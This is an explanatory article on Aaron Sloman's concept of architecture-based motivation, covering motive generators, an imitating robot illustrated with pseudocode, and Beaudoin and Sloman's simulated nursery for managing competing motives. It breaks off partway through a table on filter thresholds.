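# Architecture-based motivation: motives produced by an agent's design, not by pleasure, reward or a further goal

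## What is architecture-based motivation, and what is it opposed to?

Architecture-based motivation is the idea that some motives exist simply because a mechanism inside the agent produces them, whether the agent is an animal, a person or a machine. The agent need not expect a reward from acting on such a motive, take pleasure in it, or have some other goal that it serves. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who turned to artificial intelligence research around 1970, named the idea in a four-page note in 2009. He was arguing against the view, which he took to be widely held, that every motive must somehow benefit the agent that has it.

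Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, begins with David Hume's claim in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions". Scholars disagree over what Hume meant, and Sloman does not take a side. He draws from the line a point about design that he considers obvious. However much information an animal or machine has, and however well it reasons, plans and predicts, it will do nothing unless it also has a control mechanism that selects among the many processes its information and abilities make possible.

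A car's navigation system, for example, holds a map and can work out a route between any two points on it, but the map does not favour any destination. Something has to supply a destination before the system computes a route, let alone before the car moves.

Hume's word "passions" suggests something a person feels, but Sloman's point requires only that something selects what the agent does. The switch in a thermostat or a simple reflex would be enough. Motives are found in more complicated agents, which select by using descriptions of what to do or bring about.

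### Motives and the mechanisms that produce them

A motive here is an agent's internal specification of something to do, achieve, keep or prevent, which can influence what the agent does. This category is broad. For example, a chapter of *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (Sloman, 1978) outlines the design of an intelligent machine whose "motivational store" contains likes and dislikes, principles, hopes, fears, ambitions, plans and descriptions of situations to avoid.

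Such an item is a motive because of how the rest of the agent uses it, not because of its form. The words "door shut" could record a fact that the agent believes or an outcome that it wants. If the agent finds the door open, it will correct the belief, but if the words record a motive, it may cross the room and shut the door. In 1978 Sloman even allowed that an apparently factual sentence, such as "Jumping off objects is dangerous", could function as a motive, provided that the agent has procedures that find it and use it when it bears on a decision. A motive doesn't have to lead to action. It may have low priority, wait for a condition that never arises, or be overridden by a moral principle. It is still a motive because it could have influenced what the agent did.

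An agent's architecture is its large-scale organisation: which mechanisms it has, what each of them does and how they interact. *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996) uses the word much as people do when they talk about a building or a company, to mean the division of a whole into parts with different functions. These parts need not be separate pieces of hardware. In a computer, two lists can contain each other, and two programs can call each other as subroutines. The 1978 book therefore warned against picturing the components of a mind as parts of an engine.

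One kind of component is a motive generator, a mechanism that produces motives when certain conditions hold. Suppose a household robot has one. Whenever the robot's camera detects an open outside door with nobody near it, the generator adds a motive to shut that door to the robot's store of motives. Planning routines then find a route to the door, and the robot goes there and pushes it. The robot has no representation of heating bills, its owner's approval or a score that rises when doors close. It has the motive now only because the generator fired.

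Sloman claimed in 2009 that an agent's design can produce some motives without the agent expecting pleasure, reward or progress towards a further goal. Such a motive exists because a mechanism produced it. Whether it counts as a motive is a separate question that depends on its effects. Suppose a robot has a motive to shut a door. The motive contains a specification of the door being shut, which starts a process of planning. If a chair blocks the first route, the specification remains and can prompt a second plan. The motive can also compete with a motive to recharge the battery, and it lapses once the door is shut. A spring hinge also shuts doors, but it holds no specification of a shut door that could have any of these effects.

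An architecture-based motive has an aim. The robot's motive specifies an outcome, a shut door, exactly enough that an observer could check whether the robot had achieved it. But the robot may have no further goal that the shut door would serve, and may expect no benefit from it.

### Pleasure, expected reward and further goals

The oldest alternative to Sloman's idea is psychological hedonism, the view that people want things because they expect to enjoy them or to escape some discomfort. An agent with such motives must be able to feel pleasure or pain, and must have at least a vague expectation of what will bring them.

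Theories of expected utility drop the requirement of feeling. They represent the agent as attaching a number U(o) to each possible outcome o, and as estimating the probability P(o | a) that an action a would lead to it. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

summed over the possible outcomes, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training machines, works with a related quantity. The designer defines a numerical reward, and the agent learns to act in ways that make the reward it collects over time as large as possible. If these pictures apply to motives generally, an agent adopts a motive because acting on it promises more utility or reward than the alternatives. That is what reward-based motivation means: the agent's motives win selection through the benefit, pleasure or utility that it expects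 from them.

Sloman had already given a reason to doubt the utility picture in 1978. He argued that a human-like agent must often act fast in a complicated world, so it will need a very large stock of rules of thumb, including rules for choosing which rule to apply and for settling conflicts between them. These rules need not tend overall to optimise anything called utility, and he thought such a collection was almost certainly incompatible with what economists and some moral philosophers assume about rational decisions. This engineering argument shows that an agent could make sensible choices quickly without computing the sum above. An outside observer might still find a set of numbers that fits the choices afterwards.

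The remaining explanation is that a motive serves a further goal. For example, someone may want to catch the five o'clock train so that she can be home for dinner. Her wish to catch the train is a derived motive, adopted as a means to something else, and it would disappear if dinner were cancelled. This kind of explanation is often correct, but it cannot account for every motive, because a chain of means and ends has to stop somewhere unless it runs in a circle or goes on forever. It stops at a top-level motive, which the agent did not adopt as a means to another, and the origin of that motive needs a different kind of explanation.

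A hedonist can accept all this and reply that every chain ends in pleasure. In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) held instead that people have many independent sources of motivation, so a person's behaviour cannot be explained by deriving all their goals from a single top-level one. They distinguished goals that are important because they serve a further end from things that matter to a person in their own right, including moral and aesthetic preferences, attitudes to other people and political ideals. They postulated this as a basic feature of human motivation, citing earlier theoretical work by Sloman and by Herbert Simon, and offered no experiment that would persuade a committed hedonist.

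A motive is architecture-based, in Sloman's sense, when it appears because its generator's triggering conditions hold, and no forecast of reward helps produce it. All motivation depends on architecture in a trivial sense. Even an agent that cared only about pleasure would do so because of the way it works, and an agent that maximised expected utility would need machinery to calculate it. Sloman's term would be empty if it covered these cases. An agent with an architecture-based motive may still be pleased when it succeeds. That pleasure does not by itself make the motive reward-based, just as the draught stopping when the robot shuts the door does not show that the robot wanted warmth.

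### Where the generators come from

Explaining why a generator produces a motive today does not explain how the agent came to have the generator. It may have come from evolution, a designer, learning or a disorder. These histories matter for many purposes, but none of them changes the explanation of the individual motive.

Most of the confusion about architecture-based motivation arises because the mechanisms that produce motives often benefit someone. The engineer gave the robot its door mechanism to save heat, so the mechanism has a purpose and someone gains from it, but the purpose is the engineer's. The robot has no access to that purpose and would keep shutting doors in summer, when there is no heat to save. Evolution works in a similar way, except that it has no intentions. A mechanism may have spread through a population because animals that had it left more offspring, yet an animal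 with that mechanism may have no representation of offspring or advantage. Inferring that the animal acts for the sake of the advantage confuses the reason the mechanism spread with the animal's own reasons for acting. A motive generator that results from a disorder may produce motives that benefit nobody, and these are still motives if they affect planning and action in the usual way.

Learning complicates the distinction between architecture-based and reward-based motivation. Rewards might shape a motive generator over many trials and then play no part when it fires, so the motives it produces need not involve any expectation of reward.

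### History of the idea

The idea is older than its name. Sloman was teaching philosophy at the University of Sussex when he learned about artificial intelligence in 1969, and his 1978 book grew out of the conviction that philosophers could test ideas about the mind by trying to design one. In the book, he deliberately made the motivational store different from the goal stacks of some computer models of the time, in which a program could reach only the goal it had added last. All the store's contents were to be available together, and some would have arisen from others as means to ends. Sloman admitted that his description would not have been enough for a team of experienced programmers to build a working system.

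The online edition of the book distinguishes "motive-generators" from ordinary goals and desires, but it can't be used to date the term because Sloman revised it over many years without marking every change. The term was in use by the time of *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981). Sloman and Croucher argued that triggering a motive generator can disturb processes that other motives have started, so understanding emotions requires understanding motives and the mind's whole architecture. In a later summary, Sloman traced the key idea of this work to Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. The idea is that an agent with limited resources and many changing sources of motivation in an unpredictable world needs mechanisms that also happen to be able to produce emotional states.

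Sloman moved to the University of Birmingham in 1991, where the Cognition and Affect project studied how agents manage their motives. Sloman, Luc Beaudoin and Ian Wright summarised the project's aims in a 1994 paper, *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes*. They wanted to work out what a design must provide for an agent to cope at once with goals, desires, preferences and intentions that may be unrelated and are at different stages of processing. The research assumed from the start that an agent has many motives. Sloman did not devote a paper to the contrast with reward until the 2009 note, which appeared in the American Philosophical Association's *Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers*.

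A few writers have taken up the term since. Beaudoin's essay *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* places his 1994 doctoral thesis, on goal processing in autonomous agents, in the design-oriented tradition of Simon and Sloman. Another piece on his newsletter, *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, lists architecture-based motivation among the properties relevant to intelligence. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) argue that psychologists should explain motivated behaviour by its underlying computational processes instead of treating motivation as a black box. This supports Sloman's approach, though one could accept it and still hold that every such process ultimately depends on reward.

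### How strong the claim is

In 2009 Sloman described a way in which motives could arise without expected reward. He suggested that evolution might have used it, but did not claim to prove this. He did not deny that some motives are reward-based, and one agent could have motives of both sorts.

How much this achieves depends on the opponent. Someone who holds that motives must be reward-based, because nothing else could count as a motive, has to find a fault in the design or give up the claim of necessity. A more cautious opponent can accept that the design would work but maintain that animals are not in fact built that way. Against this second position, the note only gives readers a reason to look at the biological evidence.

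The second chapter of Sloman's 1978 book argues that a central task of science is to explain how things of various kinds are possible, and that such explanations can be valuable even when no observation could falsify them. Stephen Stich attacked this view of science in a 1981 review, Douglas Hofstadter also criticised the chapter, and Sloman was still writing replies more than thirty years later. The case for architecture-based motivation does not depend on who was right. A counterexample to a claim that something must be so only has to be coherent and workable, and anyone can check a design for both by spelling out its parts and following what happens when it runs. Sloman's counterexample is an agent that copies what it sees others do.

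## How can a system act on motives without expecting a reward?

Sloman's copying agent needs a store of beliefs, which describe how things are or recently were, and a store of desires, which are motives written in the same notation. Perception keeps adding descriptions of recent events to the beliefs, for instance that a ball rolled or that someone opened a drawer. From time to time a motive generator copies one of these descriptions into the store of desires, perhaps altering it. An intention-former then selects a desire for the agent to act on, a planner searches for actions that should bring about what the desire describes, and the agent carries out the plan.

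As a program, the agent could look like this:

```
beliefs   = {}       # what is or was so, each item with a time
desires   = {}       # what to bring about
intention = none     # the desire that now guides action

repeat:
    add descriptions of what the sensors detect to beliefs

    if the generator's trigger holds:
        event  = any recent event in beliefs
        desire = event, with its time changed to "later"
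                 and perhaps with other changes
        add desire to desires

    if intention is none and desires is not empty:
        intention = any member of desires

    if intention is not none:
        if beliefs show that intention has come about:
            remove intention from desires
            intention = none
        else:
            plan = actions that, given beliefs, lead to intention
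            if there is a plan: do its first action
```

The generator must change the time because "The ball rolled at 10:04" is already true. If the robot copied that belief word for word as a desire, the desire would already be satisfied and the robot would do nothing. The generator may also change who does what. If the belief was that Anna rolled the ball, the desire could be that the robot rolls the ball, or only that the ball rolls. In the second case, the robot would drop the desire if Anna rolled the ball again before the robot did.

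Nothing in the program represents reward. The generator reads its trigger and the recent beliefs, the intention-former reads the desires, and the planner reads the intention and the beliefs. To make the copying agent maximise reward, a programmer would have to add a way to estimate rewards and rewrite the line that picks an intention so that it picks the desire with the highest estimate. At present, that line picks any desire. An agent with many competing desires would need a better rule, but the rule could use urgency or order of arrival rather than reward.

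A planner may use numbers to compare plans, for example to prefer one with four actions to one with nine. It compares only plans for reaching an outcome that the intention has already fixed. When the store of desires is empty, the planner has nothing to compare and the robot stays where it is.

### A ball, a blocked arm and a stick

In this invented example, a robot with this program watches a child roll a ball across a kitchen floor, and the ball stops under a chair.

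| Step | New belief | Intention | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ball rolled and stopped under the chair | None | None |
| 2 | None | The ball rolls | Reach under the chair and push the ball |
| 3 | A chair leg stops the arm short of the ball | The ball rolls | None yet: no movement of the arm alone will reach |
| 4 | A stick lies by the wall | The ball rolls | Fetch the stick and push the ball with it |
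| 5 | The ball rolled again | None | None |

The generator fires between the first two steps, and the intention-former picks the only desire in the store. The intention then stays the same until the ball moves, while the plan changes because of the obstacle. The robot never works out how good it would be for the ball to roll. However, the planner can find the fourth step only if the robot already believes that one can push things with a stick. Without that belief, the robot would have no plan, but it would still have the desire and could act on it once somebody moved the chair.

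The robot also acquires a derived motive to hold the stick in its gripper. It would lose that motive if the child crawled under the chair and rolled the ball herself.

The motive to make the ball roll is hard to fit into schemes that sort all goals into given and derived ones. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which describes the AI system NARS, distinguishes original goals, which come from outside the system, from derivative goals, which the system produces from the original ones. On this account, the original goals of humans and animals are innate drives, and all their other motives are derivative. But the robot acquired a new top-level motive during ordinary activity, one that nobody gave it and that it did not derive from another goal.

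One of the robot's mechanisms copies what the robot sees, but no description of copying appears among its desires, so the planner does not treat copying as a goal. A defender of the scheme could reply that copying is the robot's original goal. If it were, the planner could also serve that goal by making the robot look for events that are easy to copy, or turn its camera away from difficult ones. The program above never produces such behaviour.

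### What planning adds to a reflex

A designer who tried to get the same behaviour from fixed reflexes would need many more rules. A rule that makes the robot swing its arm whenever it sees a ball roll would fail when a chair was in the way, so the designer would have to add another rule for chairs, and then others for sofas and closed doors. With 20 kinds of event to copy and 50 arrangements of obstacles, a separate rule for every combination would mean 1,000 rules. The copying agent needs one generator, a description of each event, and knowledge of how to get past each arrangement of obstacles, which it can use for any event. Adding another kind of event would take 50 more reflex rules, but only one new description for the copying agent. Real obstacles have features in common, so a clever designer could manage with fewer rules, but their number would still grow with the product of events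 and obstacles, while the copying agent's knowledge would grow only with the sum.

A reflex also depends on a stimulus that is present now. In the illustration, the ball had stopped before the robot did anything, and the robot had to turn away from it to fetch the stick. The stored desire kept the rolling ball relevant in the meantime. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described this feature of goals in *Difference-Engines*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). He wrote that a system with a goal treats what it encounters as something to exploit, avoid or ignore, as though it were concerned with something that does not exist yet. The stick was irrelevant to the robot until its arm failed to reach the ball.

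Reflexes are better than planning when speed matters and the right response is always the same, as when someone touches a hot pan and needs to let go. Planning takes time and fails when the agent's beliefs are wrong, but an agent can have reflexes and also plan.

### Learning without a goal of learning

By the end of the run, the robot has learned that its arm does not fit between the legs of that chair, that this stick is long enough to reach the far side, and perhaps that the ball slows down on the rug. If it later copies an event involving a cup under the same chair, the planner can use the stick straight away. The robot learned these things without any desire to learn. It needed only a perceptual system that records what happens, including when its own actions fail.

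Sloman thought evolution could favour such motive generators because of what animals learn by acting on the motives. Learning would then be the generator's function, even though the animal would not have it as a goal.

Biologists already have reason to separate a behaviour's goal from its function. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Wright held that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the surrounding light roughly constant, which experimenters can confirm with artificial lamps. He thought its function was to keep the oxygen supply constant. Okasha suspects that the real benefit is something else that varies with light, such as safety from predators, but agrees that the goal and the function can differ in this way.

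He is more doubtful about cases where the benefit comes from reaching the goal. If an animal benefits from food, and gets food by reaching a certain place, then reaching the place also helps it survive, and which of these we call the function is partly a matter of convention. This doubt applies less to the copying agent, because much of what the robot learns comes from trying to roll the ball, whether or not the ball moves. For example, it learned about the chair leg from a failed attempt.

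Reward-based designs can also make a machine explore. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the psychologists' distinction between behaviour for an external reward, such as a prize, and behaviour done for its own sake. He argues that reinforcement learning can accommodate both, because an agent's own machinery can generate reward signals. A designer might make it generate one whenever the agent meets something new or gets better at predicting what will happen. That agent could leave a toy alone once it had nothing more to learn from it, whereas Sloman's might roll the same ball a hundred times. Learning by copying takes little effort, but the agent does not direct it towards what it most needs to know. Since either design would produce exploration, seeing a young animal explore does not show which of them it has.

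### Generators that do more than copy

Sloman allowed for many variations on the copying generator. In one, the robot forms motives to reverse events it sees, such as closing a drawer that somebody has opened. In another, it forms motives to prevent an event from happening again. Preventive motives require a change to the program, which otherwise drops a desire as soon as its content becomes true. "The ball does not roll" may be true now and false in a minute, so the robot must keep the motive and keep checking.

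If the agent can work out what others are trying to do, a generator can also copy their motives. Suppose a child is reaching for a toy on a high shelf. A robot that copies the motive as "the child has the toy" will fetch the toy for her. If its generator changes this to "I have the toy", the robot will compete with her, and if the generator changes it to "the child doesn't have the toy", the robot may push the toy further back. Observers might call the first robot kind and the last one spiteful. The robots differ in how their generators edit the child's motive, and none of them needs to expect thanks or any other benefit.

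Some mechanisms might build new generators. If the robot has often seen people shut the refrigerator, a mechanism could build a generator that produces a motive to shut it whenever its door is open, even with nobody there to copy. Building the generator could involve reward, but it need not. Two robots of the same model could therefore develop different motives after a year in different homes, and their designer could not have listed those motives in advance. Beaudoin and Sloman used "motivator" for both mechanisms and representations, so in their terms such a robot acquires new motivators of both kinds.

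### In what sense a goal is absent

It can sound contradictory to say that the robot has an obvious aim and yet no goal beyond it. A distinction by David McFarland, a scientist who studied animal behaviour, helps to make the claim precise. *Goal attaining systems* (2011), a blog post about his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, summarises it with examples:

- A **goal-achieving** system recognises, at least implicitly, when it has reached a goal state. A doorbell buzzer is an example. *Guilty Robots* (2009), another post about the book, adds that such a system can change its behaviour at that point, for instance by stopping.
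- A **goal-seeking** system tends towards an end state although nothing inside it represents that state. A marble circling in a bowl ends up at the bottom.
- A **goal-directed** system contains a representation of the goal, and the representation guides what it does. The examples are a thermostat and human planning.

The copying robot is goal-directed with respect to the ball, because the description "the ball rolls" steers its planning, but it doesn't represent anything that the rolling ball would be good for. With respect to learning, it is at most goal-seeking, and it may not be even that. A goal-seeking system returns to a particular state after being disturbed, as a marble rolls back down when someone pushes it up the side of a bowl. But if someone erased the robot's beliefs about sticks, nothing in the robot would work to restore them.

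A thermostat is goal-directed in this sense, even though it only compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Unlike a thermostat, the copying robot gets new goals from what it sees and can put together a sequence of actions it has never performed before.

The table compares the robot's motive with a reflex, a derived motive and a reward maximiser. In the knee-jerk reflex, a tap below the kneecap stretches a muscle, and a signal through the spinal cord makes the leg kick.

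| Case | What starts the behaviour | Does the agent represent the outcome? | What happens if something blocks the way? | Role of expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee-jerk reflex | A tap on the tendon | No | The same muscle contracts anyway | None |
| Copying agent: make the ball roll | A generator copies a recent event | Yes | The planner looks for another route, and the motive stays | None |
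| Derived motive: get the stick | A plan for the ball requires a stick | Yes | The planner looks for another way to get the stick, or for a plan without it | None here; elsewhere it depends on the motive that the derived one serves |
| Reward maximiser | One option has the highest expected reward | In some designs; others store only a value for each action | The agent takes whatever now promises most, which may mean leaving the ball alone | It decides the choice |

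*Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues, 1989) presents a debate between scientists and philosophers about goal-directed and intentional behaviour. McFarland questioned whether science, including the study of animal behaviour, needs these concepts at all. Alan Montefiore, a philosopher, replied that one cannot explain the meaningful use of language without them, and so cannot understand human behaviour. According to Okasha, McFarland also thought that natural selection had given humans a false belief that their actions are goal-directed, apparently because he did not believe in mental representations.

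If McFarland was right, the copying agent is a poor model of any animal, because animals have no store of descriptions for a generator to copy. It would still be possible as a machine, since anyone could read the description in the robot's memory. McFarland pointed out this difference in a piece for OUPblog, his publisher's website, about a robot that seems to understand what a shepherd wants, noting that one can ask the designer about a robot but not about a dog.

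### Is the copied desire a reflex under another name?

A critic may still object that the generator fires automatically. The robot sees a ball roll, and some time later it makes a ball roll. The state in between may be just part of a long reflex, even if we call it a "desire". Minsky raised a similar worry in *Intentions*, another section of his book. A ball rolling down a slope seems to try to get round obstacles, but the trying exists only in the observer's mind. Builder, his imaginary program for stacking blocks, rebuilds its tower whenever someone knocks it down, so it seems to want a tower. Once we know how Builder works, it looks less different from the ball.

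The critic is right that the robot's desire arises automatically, without the robot deciding to form it. But when a person opens her eyes and sees that the room is light, her belief also arises automatically. It is still a belief because she can use it in reasoning about many other things. The robot's desire may similarly count as a motive if the robot can use it flexibly.

An engineer can check this by editing the store. If she deletes "the ball rolls" while the robot is fetching the stick, the robot stops, even though it saw the ball roll and the stick is still in front of it. If she adds the description to a robot that has never seen a ball roll, that robot starts trying to make one roll. If she changes "ball" to "cup", the same planner directs the robot to the cup. A reflex has no such item to edit, so she would have to rewire it.

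Psychologists who study animals have to infer motives from behaviour. Okasha describes two criteria, proposed by Anthony Dickinson, for telling goal-directed actions from habits. The first is that the action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. The second is that the animal must be sensitive to the causal connection between action and outcome, so that it can learn when a different action starts to produce the food. The copying robot meets both criteria if it records what it observes. Deleting the desire stops the behaviour, and if the stick turns out to be too limp to push anything, the planner will stop relying on it. The robot therefore meets a stricter standard than Okasha would set, since he considers the second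 criterion too demanding for animals.

Flexible behaviour alone would not show that a system is following a plan. Portia spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight, and they seem to scan the terrain beforehand as if planning a route. According to Okasha, experiments show that the spider follows a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its field of vision, which determines the direction it moves at each moment. A designer could probably write a rule that made a robot fetch a stick in one particular kitchen. Someone who saw only the spider's detour or the robot fetching the stick could easily think the animal or machine had a plan.

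The evidence against the critic is therefore how the robot works inside. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* looks for an explicit representation of the goal and an explicit process that optimises for it. The copying robot has the representation, and its planner searches for actions that would make the description true, which is at least a modest form of the process.

The two also have to be connected. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagines a robot whose fixed program fires at whatever its camera registers as blue. When a change of lenses makes yellow things register as blue, the robot fires at those, and nothing in its program can correct it. Even when the essay gives the robot human-level intelligence and it notices that it is hitting the wrong things, it cannot bring itself to fire at the blue ones, because its intelligence has no influence on the firing rule. The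 copying robot could also mistake yellow for blue if someone changed its lenses, but if it found out, its planner could take the change into account.

A system can also represent an outcome without that representation driving its behaviour. Castelfranchi, in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022), distinguishes goals that drive behaviour from the expectations in what he calls anticipatory classifiers, which react to a stimulus and also anticipate a result. Such a device could predict that a ball will roll without ever using that prediction to search for a way to make it roll.

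The copying agent could become something similar if a programmer replaced its planner with a list that paired each desire with a single action. The robot would still store "the ball rolls", and the engineer could still delete it, but the arm would keep pushing once the ball reached the chair leg. The critic would be very nearly right about that robot. The more ways the planner can use a description, the less the robot's behaviour resembles a reflex, though there may be no exact point at which the resemblance ends.

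## How does an agent with many motive generators settle on what to do?

The copying agent picks any desire in its store to act on. This does no harm when the store holds only one desire, such as rolling a ball. But in a busy kitchen, the robot might copy twenty events into its store in an hour, and other generators might add motives to recharge its battery or to move a pan from the edge of the stove. If the robot picked among these at random, its battery could run out before it chose to recharge.

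### Why many generators make control difficult

Beaudoin and Sloman distinguished two limits on what an agent can do about its motives. A person can't be in two places at once, which is an external limit, and she can't assess and plan for many motives at the same time, which is an internal one. The internal limit causes more trouble because choosing between motives takes some of the time and attention the agent is short of.

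Suppose a robot's generators produce 40 motives a minute and it needs two seconds to assess each one. Each minute's motives would take 80 seconds to assess, so the robot would fall further behind and never act. A faster processor would help only until the robot acquired more generators.

The robot has to keep watching the world while it plans and acts. If it finished each task before looking at any new motive, it would go on tidying while a child climbed towards the pan. Something therefore has to be able to interrupt it, but not so often that it gets nothing done.

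The agent also has to notice when a goal has become pointless. Beaudoin and Sloman's example is a goal to save a baby who has just died. The agent should drop that goal and the actions that served it, except for any actions that also serve other goals. If a robot is fetching a stick both to reach a ball and to prop open a window, it still needs the stick for the window after somebody else has rolled the ball to it. Beaudoin and Sloman suggested that an agent might keep something like an index of which actions serve which motives.

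### Reacting, deliberating and monitoring deliberation

In his 1996 paper on human-like agents, Sloman speculated that the human mind combines three kinds of control, which might have evolved at different times. He based this on what people can do, how intelligence might have evolved and the weaknesses of existing AI systems.

A reactive process responds as soon as its triggering conditions hold, unless another reactive process inhibits it. Many can run at once because each has its own circuit. Sloman thought insects might work entirely this way. A reactive system cannot represent several possible actions, compare them and choose one before acting.

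Reactive programs can still do a good deal. Philip Agre and David Chapman's Pengi, for example, plays an arcade game in which the player fights off bees. Agre and Chapman chose the game because it moves too fast for the player to construct plans. Pengi proposes actions that suit the current situation and selects among them. Beaudoin and Sloman objected that it selects only actions, and considers only those that bear on its immediate surroundings. An agent that hears about distant problems has to select among motives before it selects actions.

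A deliberative process combines actions in new ways for situations that no ready-made response fits. The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten kinds of action, there are a million possible sequences of six. Trying them out in the world would take too long and could be dangerous, so the agent tries some of them in an internal model. This requires a memory in which it can build temporary structures, such as two alternative plans, and compare them. Because the agent uses the same machinery for every new problem, deliberation can become overloaded, unlike reaction. People can reduce the load through practice. A learner has to think about changing gear, but an experienced driver can do it while planning a route, perhaps because the reactive system has taken over the skill.

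The third kind of process, which Sloman called meta-management, monitors and controls deliberation. It could detect that the agent has spent an hour on a problem it can't solve, or that pursuing one goal keeps spoiling another. Sloman thought that many animals deliberate without this ability to monitor themselves. He also thought that only an agent with meta-management could have certain very abstract motives, such as the desire to be honest and generous, which concern how the agent thinks and chooses.

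Sloman argued that meta-management, which monitors deliberation, could also apply its methods to itself, so the agent would not need an endless series of monitors. The agent would still not observe everything it does, since its fast reactive circuits may supply only simplified and sometimes misleading information. He compared the agent's position to that of senior managers in a large organisation.

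Reactive and deliberative processes overlap. Reactive mechanisms may carry out the individual steps of deliberation, and both kinds of process use vision, which guides a hand to a cup and helps a chess player studying the board work out a move. The division is most useful for explaining how a reactive process can trigger a motive at any moment, and how that motive can then compete for a deliberative system that is already busy.

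### One motive in a simulated nursery

Beaudoin and Sloman designed an imaginary nursery to study this competition. Robot babies wander around several play areas, where they can fall into ditches, run out of battery power, become ill or injure each other. Simple robots called nannies patrol the areas and report problems to a nursemaid, an immobile machine outside the nursery that sends back instructions. The nannies serve as the nursemaid's senses and limbs, so together they model one agent. Each report contains a description of the problem, the sender's identity and a number for the signal's intensity.

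In one scenario, a nanny in area 1 finds at time 14 that a baby's battery charge has fallen to 4. The nanny has a rule that triggers a signal when the charge is too low, and the signal gets stronger as the charge falls. Here its intensity is also 4. The nanny can respond by producing the goal that the baby has a charged battery.

The nursemaid can consider a motive only after it passes a filter, which blocks less insistent motives while the nursemaid is busy with something urgent and important. The battery signal passes the filter but has to wait because the nursemaid is dealing with an earlier signal, from time 12, that area 2 holds four babies. Babies may turn violent when more than three share an area, so the nursemaid tells a nanny to move one of them. The earlier signal had an intensity of only 3, so intensity helps a motive gain attention but doesn't determine the order in which the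 nursemaid deals with motives that have passed the filter.

The nursemaid can then assess the battery problem by considering how much the baby's survival matters, how long the charge will last, what a rescue would require and whether there is a good opportunity for one, such as an idle nanny. This assessment can be quick and rough, and an insistent motive may reach the planner without being assessed at all.

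While the nursemaid is considering what to do, another of its processes infers that an old baby has gone missing. The nursemaid prefers older babies, so this signal has an intensity of 5, and it interrupts the work on the battery. The nursemaid asks every nanny for a view of its area, arranges to send out a search party if the baby has not turned up after a few units of time, and then goes back to the battery. Beaudoin and Sloman called these choices about what to think about next "deliberation scheduling". To resume an interrupted plan, the nursemaid needs a record of how far it got, and it may have to check that its earlier assumptions still hold.

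The recharging point is in area 4, which would become overcrowded if another baby arrived. The nursemaid therefore plans for one nanny to take the baby there while another moves a different baby to area 3. If time had been short, the nursemaid could have sent the first few commands before finishing the plan. The nannies fill in details such as the route and report whether they succeeded.

Meanwhile, a second baby's battery is running low, and the nursemaid does not attend to it. An agent with limited attention will always neglect something, so this is not necessarily a fault in the design. A good design can only make it likely that the neglected things matter less.

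The scenario describes what the program should do, not an actual run. Beaudoin was still implementing the model in 1991 and developed his account of goal processing further in his 1994 thesis.

### Insistence, intensity, importance and urgency

A motive's importance is how much satisfying it matters to the agent. A derived motive can be unimportant even though it serves a vital goal, if the agent has many other ways to achieve that goal.

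Beaudoin and Sloman distinguished terminal urgency, which is how long remains before it is too late to satisfy a motive, from gradual urgency, which is how much worse the result gets with delay. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. If an essay loses five points for each day it is late, the goal of finishing it has gradual urgency. Urgency does not always increase with time. A gardener who misses the planting season has no reason to hurry until next year.

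Insistence is a motive's tendency to interrupt and hold the agent's attention. Beaudoin and Sloman treated it as a quick estimate of importance and urgency, made before the agent has considered the motive properly. In the nursery, intensity is the strength of the signal, which the sender calculates from a simple rule, and the nursemaid's design uses it as the basis for insistence. These everyday cases show how insistence, importance and urgency can come apart:

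| Motive | Important? | Urgent? | Insistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To scratch an itch during an exam | No | No | Yes |
| To make a will, at forty and in good health | Yes | No | No |
| To enter a prize draw for a worthless prize before it closes in five minutes | No | Yes | No |
| To take a vital pill that is due now, while absorbed in a novel | Yes | Yes | No |

Intensity can also be a poor guide to how much attention a problem still needs. A nanny that finds a dead baby sends a signal of fixed, high intensity, and several nannies may report the same body. Once the nursemaid has sent someone to remove it, further signals are just as intense but require no further action. The nursemaid therefore has to keep track of which motives it has already dealt with.

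Beaudoin and Sloman thought that it was often impossible to combine all these measures into one score. One goal may be good for a person's health and another for her friendships, with no common scale on which to compare them. A committee member may also oppose any proposal that involves unjustified discrimination, without giving his principle a number. They added that people's preferences can be circular, whereas scores on a common scale would always put goals in a consistent order. A defender of scores could reply that circular preferences are mistakes, or that the person changed her mind between choices. Even so, the committee member shows that a system can act on a reason without first turning it into a quantity.

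When the nursemaid considers benefits and drawbacks, it is assessing motives it already has. An agent could form a motive without forecasting any benefit, then use such a forecast to decide whether to pursue it. The motive would still be architecture-based, even though the agent's choice of what to do would depend partly on expected benefit.

### How a filter lets in the wrong motive

Beaudoin and Sloman said that the filter's threshold should vary with the importance and urgency of the task in hand, but gave no formula. As an invented example, suppose that the nursemaid rates both on a scale from 0 to 10 and sets its threshold at

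T = 1 + 0.4 × (importance + urgency).

The threshold is 1 when the nursemaid is idle. It rises to 5 when the nursemaid is dealing with an overcrowded area, which it rates 5 for both importance and urgency, and to 8.2 during a rescue, which it rates 9 for both.

In the original design, the intensity of a warning about a ditch is inversely proportional to the baby's distance from the edge. Let the insistence of such a warning be 12 divided by the distance in metres, and let a report of a dead baby always have an insistence of 9. Three signals then arrive:

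| Situation | Insistence | Idle (T = 1) | Overcrowding (T = 5) | Rescue (T = 8.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A baby sits still 2 metres from a ditch | 6 | Gets in | Gets in | Shut out |
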